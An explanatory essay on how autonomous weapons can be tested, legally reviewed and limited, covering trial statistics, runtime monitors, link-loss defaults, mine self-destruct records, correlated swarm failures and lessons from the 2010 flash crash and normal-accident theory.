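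Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because their makers can test them where people will use them. In the United States, human drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the same reasoning as the 3/n rule to calculate that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Non-fatal injuries are more common, so the fleet could show that its injury rate was no higher by driving 3.9 million miles without one, which would take about two months.

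Showing that a machine is better than people takes much more evidence. Kalra and Paddock found that if self-driving cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of proving it. Cummings would require a similar comparison for weapons that attack moving targets. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 0.5% of the civilian vehicles they meet, and a munition wrongly attacks 0.4%. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, testers would need nearly 25,000 encounters to have an 80% chance of showing the difference with 95% confidence.

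That number is large but perhaps not impossible, since wrong engagements are much more common in this example than fatal crashes are. Finding the rate of wrong engagements for soldiers is harder. Kalra and Paddock could look up how many people die on the roads, but still called that benchmark uncertain. Nobody records every civilian vehicle that soldiers saw and correctly left alone. Testers could put soldiers through the same trials as the munition, but people on a test range aren't tired, frightened or under fire.

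### What simulation, proof and stated confidence add

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need methods in addition to test drives, such as simulation and mathematical modelling. Weapon designers can use the same methods, and each helps with a different part of the problem.

A computer can simulate 30,000 encounters overnight, including some that would be too dangerous to stage on a test range, such as children running past a tank. In December 2025 GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon's test policies require repeated rounds of testing, with tools such as digital twins (detailed computer models of real systems).

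Relying on simulated tests means assuming that the simulator includes whatever would make the weapon fail. A million simulated runs without an error support an error rate below 3 in a million, but only inside the simulator. If 1% of real encounters involve something the programmers left out, and the weapon makes a mistake in 10% of those, its real error rate is at least 1 in 1,000, more than 300 times that bound. Engineers can look for such gaps by running some scenarios both live and in the simulator, then correcting the simulator if the results differ. Matching results are good evidence that the simulator is accurate for those scenarios and similar ones, but weaker evidence about anything it leaves out.

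In a formal proof, engineers state a rule precisely and show mathematically that the program can never break it. They might prove that the software never sends the command to attack while the weapon's estimated position is outside a set boundary. Such a proof would be stronger evidence about that rule than millions of test flights, because it covers every possible input, which no number of flights can do.

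A proof that a weapon follows a rule assumes that the rule matches what people want and that the rest of the machine works as described. If jamming shifts the estimated position by 2 kilometres, the proof is still correct, but the munition may attack outside its permitted area. Proof is also of little use for target recognition, because nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels show a tank. Proof therefore works best for simple limits that the weapon enforces on itself.

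Recognition software can also give each identification a confidence score, and the weapon can be set not to attack when the score is below a certain level. This helps if the scores are calibrated, which means that about 99% of the identifications scored at 99% are correct. Testers can check this by counting the mistakes among those identifications. By the same arithmetic, it takes about 3,000 cases without a mistake to support a claim of 99.9%.

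Calibration measured in testing is reliable only if the battlefield resembles the test cases. The software might identify a new kind of farm vehicle as a tank with 99% confidence and be wrong every time. Good calibration overall can also hide poor calibration for one class of vehicle. Some software can flag objects unlike anything in its training data, which would be a useful reason to hold fire. But testers have to check how well it does this too, and they can't check it on objects nobody has thought of.

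The three methods work best together. Engineers could prove that the munition never attacks when its confidence is below a set level, use simulation to look for situations in which it is confident and wrong, and then test the worst of these in live flights. This would make a much stronger case than 600 flights without a failure, but it would still depend on the developers having thought of the things that matter.

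### Updates and learning in the field

A munition's test record covers only the software version that was tested. If engineers change the software to ignore a new type of decoy, the change may also affect its classification of lorries. The 600 clean trials were of the old version, so the engineers should restart the count from zero unless they can show that the change doesn't affect how the software classifies lorries.

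Repairs after a failed trial have the same effect. If the munition attacks a vehicle in trial 400 and the engineers fix the fault, the new version is probably better, but it has not yet passed any trials. Butler and Finelli call any estimate for the repaired program a form of extrapolation. Kalra and Paddock make a similar point about cars, where verifying each improvement would take many millions of miles of driving.

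This conflicts with the need to keep up with an enemy. If an army updates its software every two weeks, and 3,000 trials take two months, the version in use will never have passed those trials. Engineers can reduce the delay by storing sensor recordings from earlier trials and running each new version on them, which takes hours and will catch many mistakes. But if they keep adjusting the software until it does well on the recordings, a good result is no longer good evidence of how it will perform in new situations, so testers should keep some recordings that the engineers never see.

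The problem is worse for a weapon that keeps learning after release. As Hua explains, some learning systems have no separate training phase. They try different actions while operating and adjust to the results. Two munitions that leave the factory identical may then behave differently after a month in different places, and neither will be the version that testers examined. A weapon that learns by trial and error will also make mistakes, which could include attacks on civilians.

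An armed force can avoid much of this by freezing the software before each release. The munitions would still record what they encountered, and engineers could use the recordings to train a new version, then test and distribute it. The weapon would adapt more slowly, but people would know which version they were releasing and how it had performed.

### What a legal review can learn from trials

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers ask whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a particular military target and limit its effects. Each state conducts its own reviews and doesn't have to publish them. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but it reviews weapons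 under its own policy.

Reviewers can learn much of what they need to know about an ordinary bomb from its accuracy and blast radius, which change little from place to place, but for an autonomous weapon they need to know how often it attacks the wrong things, and where. A report of no wrong engagements in trials is not enough, because if there were only 60 trials, the upper bound on the error rate is 5%, which would allow 15 wrong engagements in the busy valley. Reviewers should also ask how many trials there were, who chose them, which version of the software the testers used, and what happened after any failures.

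Trials can show that a weapon is unacceptable much more quickly than they can show that it is safe. If a munition attacks 5 of the first 20 ambulances it meets, reviewers can reject it for use where ambulances may be present without running thousands more trials. A good record is most useful for setting the conditions in which a weapon may be used. Reviewers could approve a munition for open desert in clear weather and require new trials before anyone uses it near towns or in fog.

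Trials can provide part of the evidence that a weapon meets Schuller's standard of reasonably predictable compliance with the law. They can show how well the munition distinguishes tanks from lorries, but not whether a particular attack would do excessive harm. The review therefore can't replace the commander's judgement before each release, though the commander can use it to check which conditions the testers covered.

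A review done before the weapon enters service may also go out of date. If an update changes which objects the weapon attacks, it makes sense to review the new version as a new weapon. Fully reviewing every small update would be slow, so reviewers might agree beforehand which changes need only a check on stored recordings and which need new trials.

Manufacturers may not have enough reason to look for failures themselves. Cummings wrote that the United States protected them from liability for battlefield accidents, and she thought that policy should end, especially for autonomous weapons. Liability would give manufacturers more reason to pay for the trials in fog, but it might also make them more reluctant to share the results, so reviewers would still need independent testers.

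### Independent testing in the United States after 2025

In the United States, much of the independence of weapons testing comes from the Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. It oversees realistic trials of new weapons and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Congress created it in 1983 after malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

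In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office. His order said the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed weapons delivery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

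GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a June audit, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. Some oversaw programmes outside their expertise. A letter to Hegseth from members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites the audit's findings that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and that the number of weapon programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173. Its signatories oppose the cuts, but they give page references to the audit. GAO attributes the drop in programmes overseen to several factors, so staffing may not explain all of it.

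The office supervises and assesses trials, but the armed services run most of them. So the cuts won't necessarily reduce the number of trials, but they leave fewer independent people to ask whether 600 trials were enough, or whether any took place in fog. The cuts also ended the office's support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. Staff told the auditors that they had little access to that data for about two months. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data. Such a store could be especially valuable for autonomous weapons, because testers could run new software on recordings from old trials.

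The audit covered all kinds of weapons, so it doesn't show how many autonomous ones went without independent oversight. The gap in oversight is widest among programmes on a fast track that skips some of the usual steps. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, according to the letter, but by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110. GAO also reported concerns that the armed services might be using the fast track to avoid realistic testing. Drones with frequently updated software seem likely to be put on a fast track, since a slow process would leave them out of date.

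It has also become harder for outsiders to learn which weapons fail their trials. The office used to publish unclassified annual reports on the problems it found, but by 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of them from the office's website. The letter asked for the reports to be restored and for the analysis behind their removal.

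## Which limits still hold once contact is lost?

It is much easier to show that a timer works than that recognition software does. A timer needs only a clock and a power supply, which work the same way over a town as over a desert. Heat, cold and vibration can upset them, but testers can reproduce those on a bench. A laboratory can also run hundreds of timers at once, so thousands of trials don't take long. If the timer is separate from the recognition software, its test record also stays valid when engineers update that software. (Figures in the examples below are illustrative unless a source is named.)

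### A monitor that overrides the main software

Engineers can use the same separation to control software that is too complex to check completely. In this arrangement, called runtime assurance, a small monitor program sits between the main software and the parts that steer and fire the weapon. The monitor checks each command against a few fixed rules. If a command would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and switches the weapon to a simple backup routine, such as disarming and turning back. Engineers then have to show only that the monitor catches violations in time and that the backup works, not that the main software always behaves well.

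The monitor has to act early. Suppose a munition flies at 50 metres per second, the monitor checks its position once a second, the position may be wrong by 100 metres, and the munition needs 250 metres to turn. The munition must therefore begin its turn 400 metres before the boundary. In a square 5 kilometres on each side, that leaves an inner square of 4.2 kilometres, so the safety margin takes up about 29% of the area. A commander who doesn't want to lose that area may be tempted to draw a bigger square.

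A monitor also has to be independent of what it checks. If the main software starts to steer the munition out of the area in 1 flight in 100, and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those errors, a munition escapes about once in 100,000 flights. But if both rely on the same satellite receiver, and the enemy feeds it false signals in 1 flight in 200, the munition may escape in almost 1 flight in 200. The monitor should therefore have its own way to locate the munition and a direct way to disarm the warhead.

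Like formal proof, a monitor works best for simple limits. It can enforce "never attack outside this square", but to enforce "never attack civilians" it would need recognition software at least as good as the software it was checking.

### Measures on the weapon, the surroundings and the operator's role

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, sort the measures for human control into three kinds:

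- Measures on the weapon restrict its targets, area, duration and effects, and add fail-safe mechanisms.
- Measures on the environment keep civilians away, for example with an exclusion zone at sea or fences and warnings on land.
- Measures on the interaction between people and machine allow someone to supervise the weapon and intervene.

Jamming can remove supervision altogether, and Boulanin and colleagues say this possibility increases the need for the other measures. Fences don't need a radio link, but an army can't easily fence off land that the enemy holds. So over enemy territory, the measures on the weapon may be all that is left. (States included similar limits in the elements they agreed in September 2026.)

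Boulanin and colleagues don't think these measures can always replace a supervisor. A weapon that attacks objects might operate without one in some narrow circumstances, if the other measures make it certain enough that protected people and objects are safe. A weapon that attacks people is likely to need human involvement in all circumstances, because a soldier may surrender or be wounded at any moment. This implies that an anti-personnel weapon should stop attacking when its link fails, however reliable its timer is.

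### How each limit can fail

An area limit is only as reliable as the weapon's estimate of its own position. If jamming blocks the satellite signals, the weapon can work out its position from its motion sensors, but the error grows over time. An error that grows by 20 metres a minute reaches 600 metres after half an hour. A cautious design would shrink the permitted area as the error grew, and end the search when the remaining area was too small. False signals are more dangerous than missing ones because the position looks normal. Motion sensors will reveal a sudden jump of 2 kilometres, but if an enemy shifts the signal slowly enough, the change may stay within the sensors' usual error.

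Fuel puts a limit on range that no signal can change, but the limit is very loose. Ignoring wind, a munition that can fly for 30 minutes at 50 metres per second can reach anything within 90 kilometres, an area about a thousand times that of the 5-kilometre square.

A limit on duration is more robust, since a clock runs without any input from outside the weapon, but it can still fail if designers define it badly. If the timer starts when the search begins instead of at launch, it doesn't limit the flight of a munition that gets lost on the way. Designers must also decide what happens when time runs out five seconds into a ten-second dive. The situation can also change before the timer expires, which is why Boulanin and colleagues want strict limits on how long these weapons operate, with other restrictions for those that operate longest.

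The most dependable limit on the number of attacks is the number of warheads a weapon carries. If a weapon carries six warheads but may use only two, the limit depends on a software counter, which a monitor can check. Both limits apply to each weapon separately, so a commander who releases 50 single-warhead munitions has allowed 50 attacks. Neither limits the harm from a single attack, which could be very large if the munition hits a fuel tanker in a busy street.

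A limit on target type is the weakest, because the same recognition software that misidentifies targets also enforces the limit. A monitor could add a crude check, such as a veto on attacking anything less than 5 metres long, which would protect most cars but not buses. Users can also load a list of places the weapon must not strike, such as hospitals, but this too depends on the weapon's estimate of its position. If false signals shift that estimate by 2 kilometres, the protected area shifts by the same distance and leaves the hospital unprotected.

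Weapons can also be designed to stop working on their own. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), the CCW's protocol on mines, distinguishes between self-destruction, in which a mechanism destroys the munition, and self-deactivation, in which a necessary part such as a battery runs out permanently. Self-destruction removes the weapon quickly, but the mechanism can fail, and the explosion can injure anyone nearby. Self-deactivation is less likely to fail because a battery runs down without any mechanism, but it may take months and leaves the explosive in place.

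### What should a weapon do when its link fails?

If a weapon normally has a link, its designers must decide what it does when the link fails. Each option carries a different risk.

| Default action | Main dangers | Where it makes most sense |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a set place | It may fly armed over friendly troops, or lead the enemy to the launch site; it needs a good estimate of its position | Before it reaches the target area |
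| Wait for the link | It uses up fuel, the enemy may shoot it down, and the scene may change before contact resumes | Short breaks over empty ground |
| Abort, disarm and come down | It may crash into people or houses, and the enemy may recover it | Where users have chosen a safe place for it to come down |
| Continue | Nobody can call off a wrong attack | Where any attack within the limits would be lawful |

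Designers also have to decide how long the signal must be absent before the weapon treats the link as lost. If the signal drops out for 3 seconds about 40 times an hour, a weapon that aborts after 2 seconds without a signal will rarely finish a search. One that waits a minute may fly 3 kilometres, or complete an attack, before the default action begins.

If munitions always turn back when they lose contact, an enemy can defend against them cheaply with a jammer. The force using the munitions therefore has a reason to let them continue without contact, even though this is more dangerous for civilians near the target.

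A weapon's default action on losing contact should probably depend on the stage of its flight. Boulanin and colleagues observe that a weapon may need less supervision while it travels than when it is armed and searching. A munition might therefore return if it lost contact on the way and abort if it was already searching. It might continue only in the last few seconds of an attack that a person had approved, when a sudden swerve could be more dangerous than the attack itself.

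### The law of mines

Long before drones existed, states were writing rules for weapons that nobody could recall. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, thousands of sea mines around Russia's eastern ports damaged both fleets in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and did considerable damage to commercial shipping during and after the war. The leading naval powers then wanted a ban, especially on unanchored mines, but emerging naval powers wanted to keep the weapon.

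States compromised in 1907 with Hague Convention VIII. It prohibited unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceased to control them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose. The one-hour rule also limited how far a live mine could drift. In a current of 1 metre per second, a mine drifts 3.6 kilometres in an hour but about 600 kilometres in a week.

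The convention had large gaps. States whose mines didn't yet meet the standard promised only to convert them "as soon as possible", and Britain failed to get a deadline. The convention covered contact mines, so later mines that react to a ship's magnetism or noise fall outside its literal terms, and it never strictly applied in any later war. *The Use of Submarine Mines* reproduces a British Admiralty complaint from the First World War that German mines in the North Sea did not become harmless after a certain number of hours. This was an accusation against an enemy, so we can't use it to estimate how many mines failed. But Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, judged that the mining campaigns of both world wars amply showed how inadequate the 1907 controls were.

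The CCW's 1996 rules for land mines are more precise. Makers must design remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, such as those scattered by aircraft or artillery, so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 activated mines still work after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines and they all arm, the limits allow up to 1,000 to remain after 30 days and up to 10 to still work after 120. If the two mechanisms fail independently and self-destruction just meets its limit, the backup may fail in no more than 1% of the remaining mines.

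Anti-personnel mines that soldiers place by hand must meet the same standard unless they are inside a marked and guarded area with a fence or similar barrier. Under the law, controlling the area can therefore replace a limit built into the weapon. The rules are much weaker for remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, which need an "effective" mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no numbers for them. Even for anti-personnel mines, the percentages are standards for design and construction, and the protocol gives no method for checking them in the field.

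### Did the timers work?

The best evidence from a war comes from Kuwait in 1991. US forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines in Kuwait and Iraq during the Gulf War, with timers set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. According to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), the Pentagon claimed that 99.99% of such mines self-destruct, so about 12 should have failed. But a company that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported finding 1,977. The war predates the 1996 rules, so it isn't evidence of whether anyone complied with them.

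The Department of Defense disputed the company's data, saying that the company had counted 746 artillery-fired anti-vehicle mines although US forces had fired only 432. This serious discrepancy suggests that the company misidentified some mines or that the military's records were incomplete. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on those mines. The company also reported 1,046 air-dropped Gator mines, and US forces reported using 116,770. If both figures are right, at least 0.9% of Gators failed, about 90 times the claimed rate. The real rate was higher if there were also failed Gators in the other sectors or in Iraq.

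GAO noted that the Pentagon offered no alternative count. The Pentagon official in charge of the mine programme had visited the clearance operation and thought the company's techniques and records were thorough and accurate. The company's pay also depended on the area it cleared, so it had no obvious reason to inflate the number of mines.

A failure rate of 0.9% would still have been well within the later 10% limit. The Gators would have exceeded it only if roughly ten times as many failed mines had lain elsewhere. Whether they would have met the limit of 1 in 1,000 after 120 days is less clear. Most of their batteries had probably run out, but the clearance teams treated the mines as hazardous. Some workers believed that Gators had exploded with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat. Such a mine can still kill someone, even if it may no longer "function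 as a mine" in the protocol's sense.

The Pentagon's confidence rested partly on trials of almost 67,000 mines, none of which remained live. By the 3/n rule, this supports a failure rate below about 1 in 22,000, but only for conditions like those at the proving ground. In Kuwait the wind buried mines in sand, and army manuals warned that snow, slopes, vegetation and hard surfaces also made self-destructing mines less reliable. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm*, an earlier report on cluster munitions, cautioned that failure rates in combat may differ from those in acceptance tests.

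Other military documents suggest that the mines were less reliable than the Pentagon claimed. According to a 1998 army manual, 2 to 5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. Bomb disposal teams waited 22 days before approaching Gators, although the longest timer setting was 15 days. In one test of another mine system, Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed, or about 12%. But 24 of those 66 had never armed, and GAO mentions only one hazardous dud. A failure rate can therefore be misleading unless it is clear what the testers counted as a failure.

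Even mines that worked properly endangered some troops. According to one army report, the Air Force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, so ground units ended up in minefields they didn't know about. The timers would have helped these units only if the troops had known where the mines were and when the timers would run out. The 1996 protocol requires forces to record the estimated location of remotely delivered mines, their number and type, when they were laid and how long their timers run.

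Better evidence may come from Ukraine. Mine Action Review's *Ukraine Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) reports that the United States announced two transfers of self-destructing anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024. But there appears to be no published failure rate for those mines in use.

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines, even those with a timer that makes them self-destruct, and 162 countries are bound by it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew in 2025 and 2026. Ukraine, which is still a party, has used new mines that drones can deliver. The weaker limits of 1996 matter more as states leave the ban.

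### A ceiling on harm

Suppose a commander releases 20 munitions, each with one warhead, over the 5-kilometre square for 30 minutes. If the manufacturer is right that the cut-off fails in only 1 munition in 10,000, there is a 0.2% chance that at least one will keep searching after the deadline. If the real rate is 1 in 100, close to the minimum that the Gator figures suggest, the chance is about 18%. Both percentages assume that the munitions fail independently. The commander should therefore also plan for what is just outside the limits, for instance by keeping the square well away from a town.

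If all the limits hold, the munitions will carry out at most 20 attacks, all inside the square and within the half hour. The commander can rely on this maximum without knowing how good the recognition software is. Twenty attacks might be acceptable over empty desert even if the software was wrong every time. But if the square covered farmland with a clinic, the munitions could hit the clinic and 19 civilian lorries without breaking any limit on area, time or number.

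## What happens when many autonomous systems interact?

Calculations for a single weapon can hide the chance that many weapons will fail at once. The 18% chance that at least one of 20 munitions will search past its deadline assumes that their cut-offs fail independently. If the munitions all run the same timer software, and a fault affects every copy, there may instead be a 1% chance that all 20 keep searching. (Figures in the examples below are illustrative unless a source is named.)

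### The same mistake in every weapon

If an army releases 100 drones, each with a 1% chance of a wrong engagement, it will average one wrong engagement per release. The chance of a disaster, however, depends on whether the drones' errors are linked.

| How the errors arise | Average | Chance of none | Chance of five or more | Chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each drone fails independently | 1 | 37% | 0.3% | Practically zero |
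| Two suppliers, with 50 drones each that fail together | 1 | 98% | 2% | 0.01% |
| All 100 fail together | 1 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

Buying drones from two suppliers makes the typical disaster half as large but about twice as likely. That may still be worthwhile if an army could survive losing 50 vehicles to its own drones but not 100. The benefit depends on the two suppliers' programs having different faults, which using separate teams of programmers doesn't guarantee.

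Shared errors also make a good record less reassuring. If the army has released 100 drones on each of 50 occasions without a wrong engagement, it has 5,000 successful flights. The 3/n rule would then put the upper bound on the error rate at about 0.06%, provided the drones err independently. But if all the drones released on an occasion succeed or fail together, the army has run only 50 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 6%.

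In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) recounts that eight American F-22 fighters were on their first deployment to the Pacific when all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew about the date line, but the tests hadn't revealed how the software would respond to it. The pilots got back to Hawaii by following their tanker aircraft, which didn't have the fault.

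Scharre argues that human soldiers protect an army against this kind of failure because they differ from one another. One soldier's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. He therefore wants armed forces to consider the total damage that all weapons of one type could do if they failed together, even if each weapon is less error-prone than a soldier.

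This seems right, although people's errors aren't fully independent either. The Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same computer. The difference is partly one of time, because an army that learns of one crew's mistake can warn the others before they repeat it, but can't warn munitions that have no radio.

The damage from a shared fault also depends on the type of weapon. Scharre compares four weapons that could use the same seeker to find radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that someone has chosen, so a faulty seeker has little opportunity to find the wrong one. A Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours but can hit only one wrong target. A reusable drone that asks a person to approve each target may also hit one wrong target, but the person can then stop it. If the drone didn't need approval, it could keep attacking wrong targets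 until it ran out of missiles.

An army can reduce the risk by releasing its weapons in stages. If it sends 10 of the 100 drones first and checks what they hit, a fault that affects every drone will probably show up before the other 90 take off. The army needs only some way to observe the results, not a link to the drones. But releasing them in stages warns the enemy, and it doesn't help if the fault appears only when all 100 are flying together.

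### Simple rules, unexpected groups

A group of weapons can also have faults that no single weapon has, because each weapon responds to the others. Suppose 50 drones follow a convoy of 50 civilian lorries, one drone to each lorry. A drone attacks if its software scores the vehicle at least 0.9 for resemblance to a military lorry. These lorries normally score 0.85, but glare has a 1% chance of raising each score to 0.95. If the drones work separately, they will make 0.5 wrong attacks on average.

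The designers then add a sensible rule. Military lorries tend to travel together, so each drone adds 0.1 to its vehicle's score if a neighbouring drone has marked a target. When glare causes one drone to mark its lorry wrongly, the scores of the neighbouring lorries rise to 0.95, so their drones mark them too, and the error spreads along the convoy. There is a 39% chance that glare causes this error in at least one of the 50 drones, in which case the drones attack all 50 lorries. The average number of wrong attacks rises from 0.5 to about 20.

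No drone has malfunctioned, and testing each one alone would never reveal the problem. The designers could limit it by letting drones respond only to marks that their neighbours made without the extra 0.1. An error could then spread to at most two other lorries, and the average would be about 1.5, still three times the average when the drones worked separately.

### What can be proved about a swarm?

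Engineers can prove how some groups will behave. Suppose 20 drones have slightly different estimates of where the northern boundary of their search area is. Each one repeatedly replaces its estimate with the average of its own and its neighbours'. In 2003 the engineers Ali Jadbabaie, Jie Lin and Stephen Morse proved that a group following this kind of rule will come to agree, even as the links between its members change. The shared estimate will lie between the lowest and highest starting estimates.

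The proof assumes that every drone follows the rule and that links connect the whole group often enough, directly or through other drones. If jamming splits the group, each half may settle on a different boundary. If a fault stops one drone from changing its estimate, the other 19 gradually converge on that estimate, even if it places the boundary 2 kilometres too far north.

Other methods of reaching agreement can tolerate some faulty or captured members. A 1982 computer science result showed that, with unsigned messages, more than two-thirds of the members must be reliable. A group of 20 can therefore tolerate at most six that send false messages, provided that messages between reliable members arrive. Agreement also doesn't make an estimate correct. If false satellite signals mislead all 20 drones in the same way, they will agree on the wrong boundary.

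Limits that each weapon can apply on its own, such as a boundary or a single warhead, are easier to guarantee. A limit of three attacks for the whole group is much harder to enforce, because each drone needs information about what the others have done. Without reliable communication links, the safest method is to arm only three drones.

### Weapons that react to an enemy's weapons

An army can test its own drones together but not with the enemy's, and how the two groups behave may depend on both sides' programs.

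Suppose two countries patrol a disputed border with drones. Country A's software counts the drones approaching from the other side and sends 20% more than it sees. Country B's sends 10% more. Each exchange multiplies the number by 1.2 × 1.1, or 1.32, so five drones become about 80 after ten exchanges, or five minutes if each exchange takes 30 seconds. But if B's software sends 20% fewer drones than it sees, the multiplier is 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, and the number of drones slowly falls.

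Country A's software is the same in both cases, so testing that software alone could not show which will happen. Country A could ask a team to play the part of Country B, or study captured drones, but Country B may update its software the next week. As Scharre points out, rivals are unlikely to share their algorithms, and a country whose weapons behave predictably gives its enemy a way to trick them. Keeping the algorithms secret protects each side from such tricks, but it also makes accidental escalation more likely.

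*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions the fear that such reactions could lead to "flash wars", a term that comes from the stock market.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a September report by the two US market regulators, the company used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

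High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster, although few firms wanted to keep what they bought. In one 14-second period the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. The selling program completed its sale in about 20 minutes, when it would normally have taken hours. By then the Dow Jones index had at one point been down by nearly 10%, and most of the fall had happened within a few minutes.

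At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures contract for five seconds. During the pause, some of the pressure to sell eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

The pause didn't end the disruption in individual shares, which many firms had stopped trading. For some minutes, shares in a few well-known companies sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

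The cause of the crash is still in dispute. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market, and he later pleaded guilty. Scharre quotes a regulator's head of enforcement, who said the trader was "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance of orders that contributed to the crash. Independent research suggests a combination of causes. But Scharre finds wide agreement that automated trading at least made the crash worse, and that is enough for the comparison with weapons. Programs can interact in harmful ways that their owners never intended, and it may be hard to tell afterwards what started the interaction.

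### What could call a pause in a war?

The exchange could stop the fall because every order for the contract passed through it, so it could pause all the traders at once without giving any of them an advantage. Nobody has that power over two armies. If one side's weapons stop for five seconds, the other side may attack during the pause. A missile strike also can't be undone the way an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade.

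Each side could give its own weapons a circuit breaker, like those that halt stock trading. Suppose a group of drones is expected to make about one attack every ten minutes, and its software makes it hold fire and wait for orders after six attacks within ten minutes. If attacks occurred independently at the expected rate, chance alone would trigger the rule in only about 1 in 1,700 ten-minute periods. But an enemy who learned the rule could trigger it with six cheap decoys, then attack while the drones waited. Even on the stock market, circuit breakers don't prevent every fall. According to Scharre, they halted trading more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015.

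Rivals can also agree on rules beforehand. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for avoiding dangerous incidents at sea, including a ban on warships simulating attacks on each other's ships. Similar rules for drones might require them to keep a certain distance from crewed ships or give a warning before firing. According to Breaking Defense, Tom Shugart of CNAS considers the existing air and sea rules inadequate or ambiguous for unmanned craft. Experts in a tabletop game he convened concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols even if China rejected or broke them. Following rules that a rival ignores makes sense when they prevent accidents and sacrifice little military advantage, but it is less convincing for a rule to hold fire, which may put the side that obeys it at a considerable disadvantage.

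Communication helps only if the two sides believe each other. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Moscow had a hotline to Washington, but Scharre notes that an American denial would have meant little, since the United States would also have denied a real attack. Soviet doctrine required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to report the attack to his superiors, but he thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov could interrupt the process only because the warning went through a person, who had a few minutes to think and used his own judgement.

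### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow called accidents like these "normal" because they follow from how a system works, though they may be rare. He thought a system was prone to them if its parts interact in ways that people can't foresee and are tightly coupled, so one failure quickly leads to another with little time to intervene.

His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut down the pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that showed this. Another valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open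 one.

Scharre sees the same pattern in the second Patriot shootdown of 2003. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army kept its batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. When a false missile track appeared, probably because of electromagnetic interference, an operator brought one battery to "ready", having overlooked or forgotten that it was in automatic mode. The battery fired, and the missile hit an American F/A-18. Investigators never established why the missile headed for that aircraft. The standby safeguard failed because the false track and the operator's mistake occurred together.

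Scharre argues that even a very unlikely error will happen if there are enough opportunities for it. For example, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while 60 Patriot batteries were operating, so the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Simple weapons have the same problem, and a planner can allow for it if the error rate is known. Scharre's more troubling claim, taken from Perrow, is that nobody can accurately estimate in advance how often a complex, tightly coupled system will have accidents. If he is right, an army that releases thousands of interacting weapons may not know what risk it is accepting.

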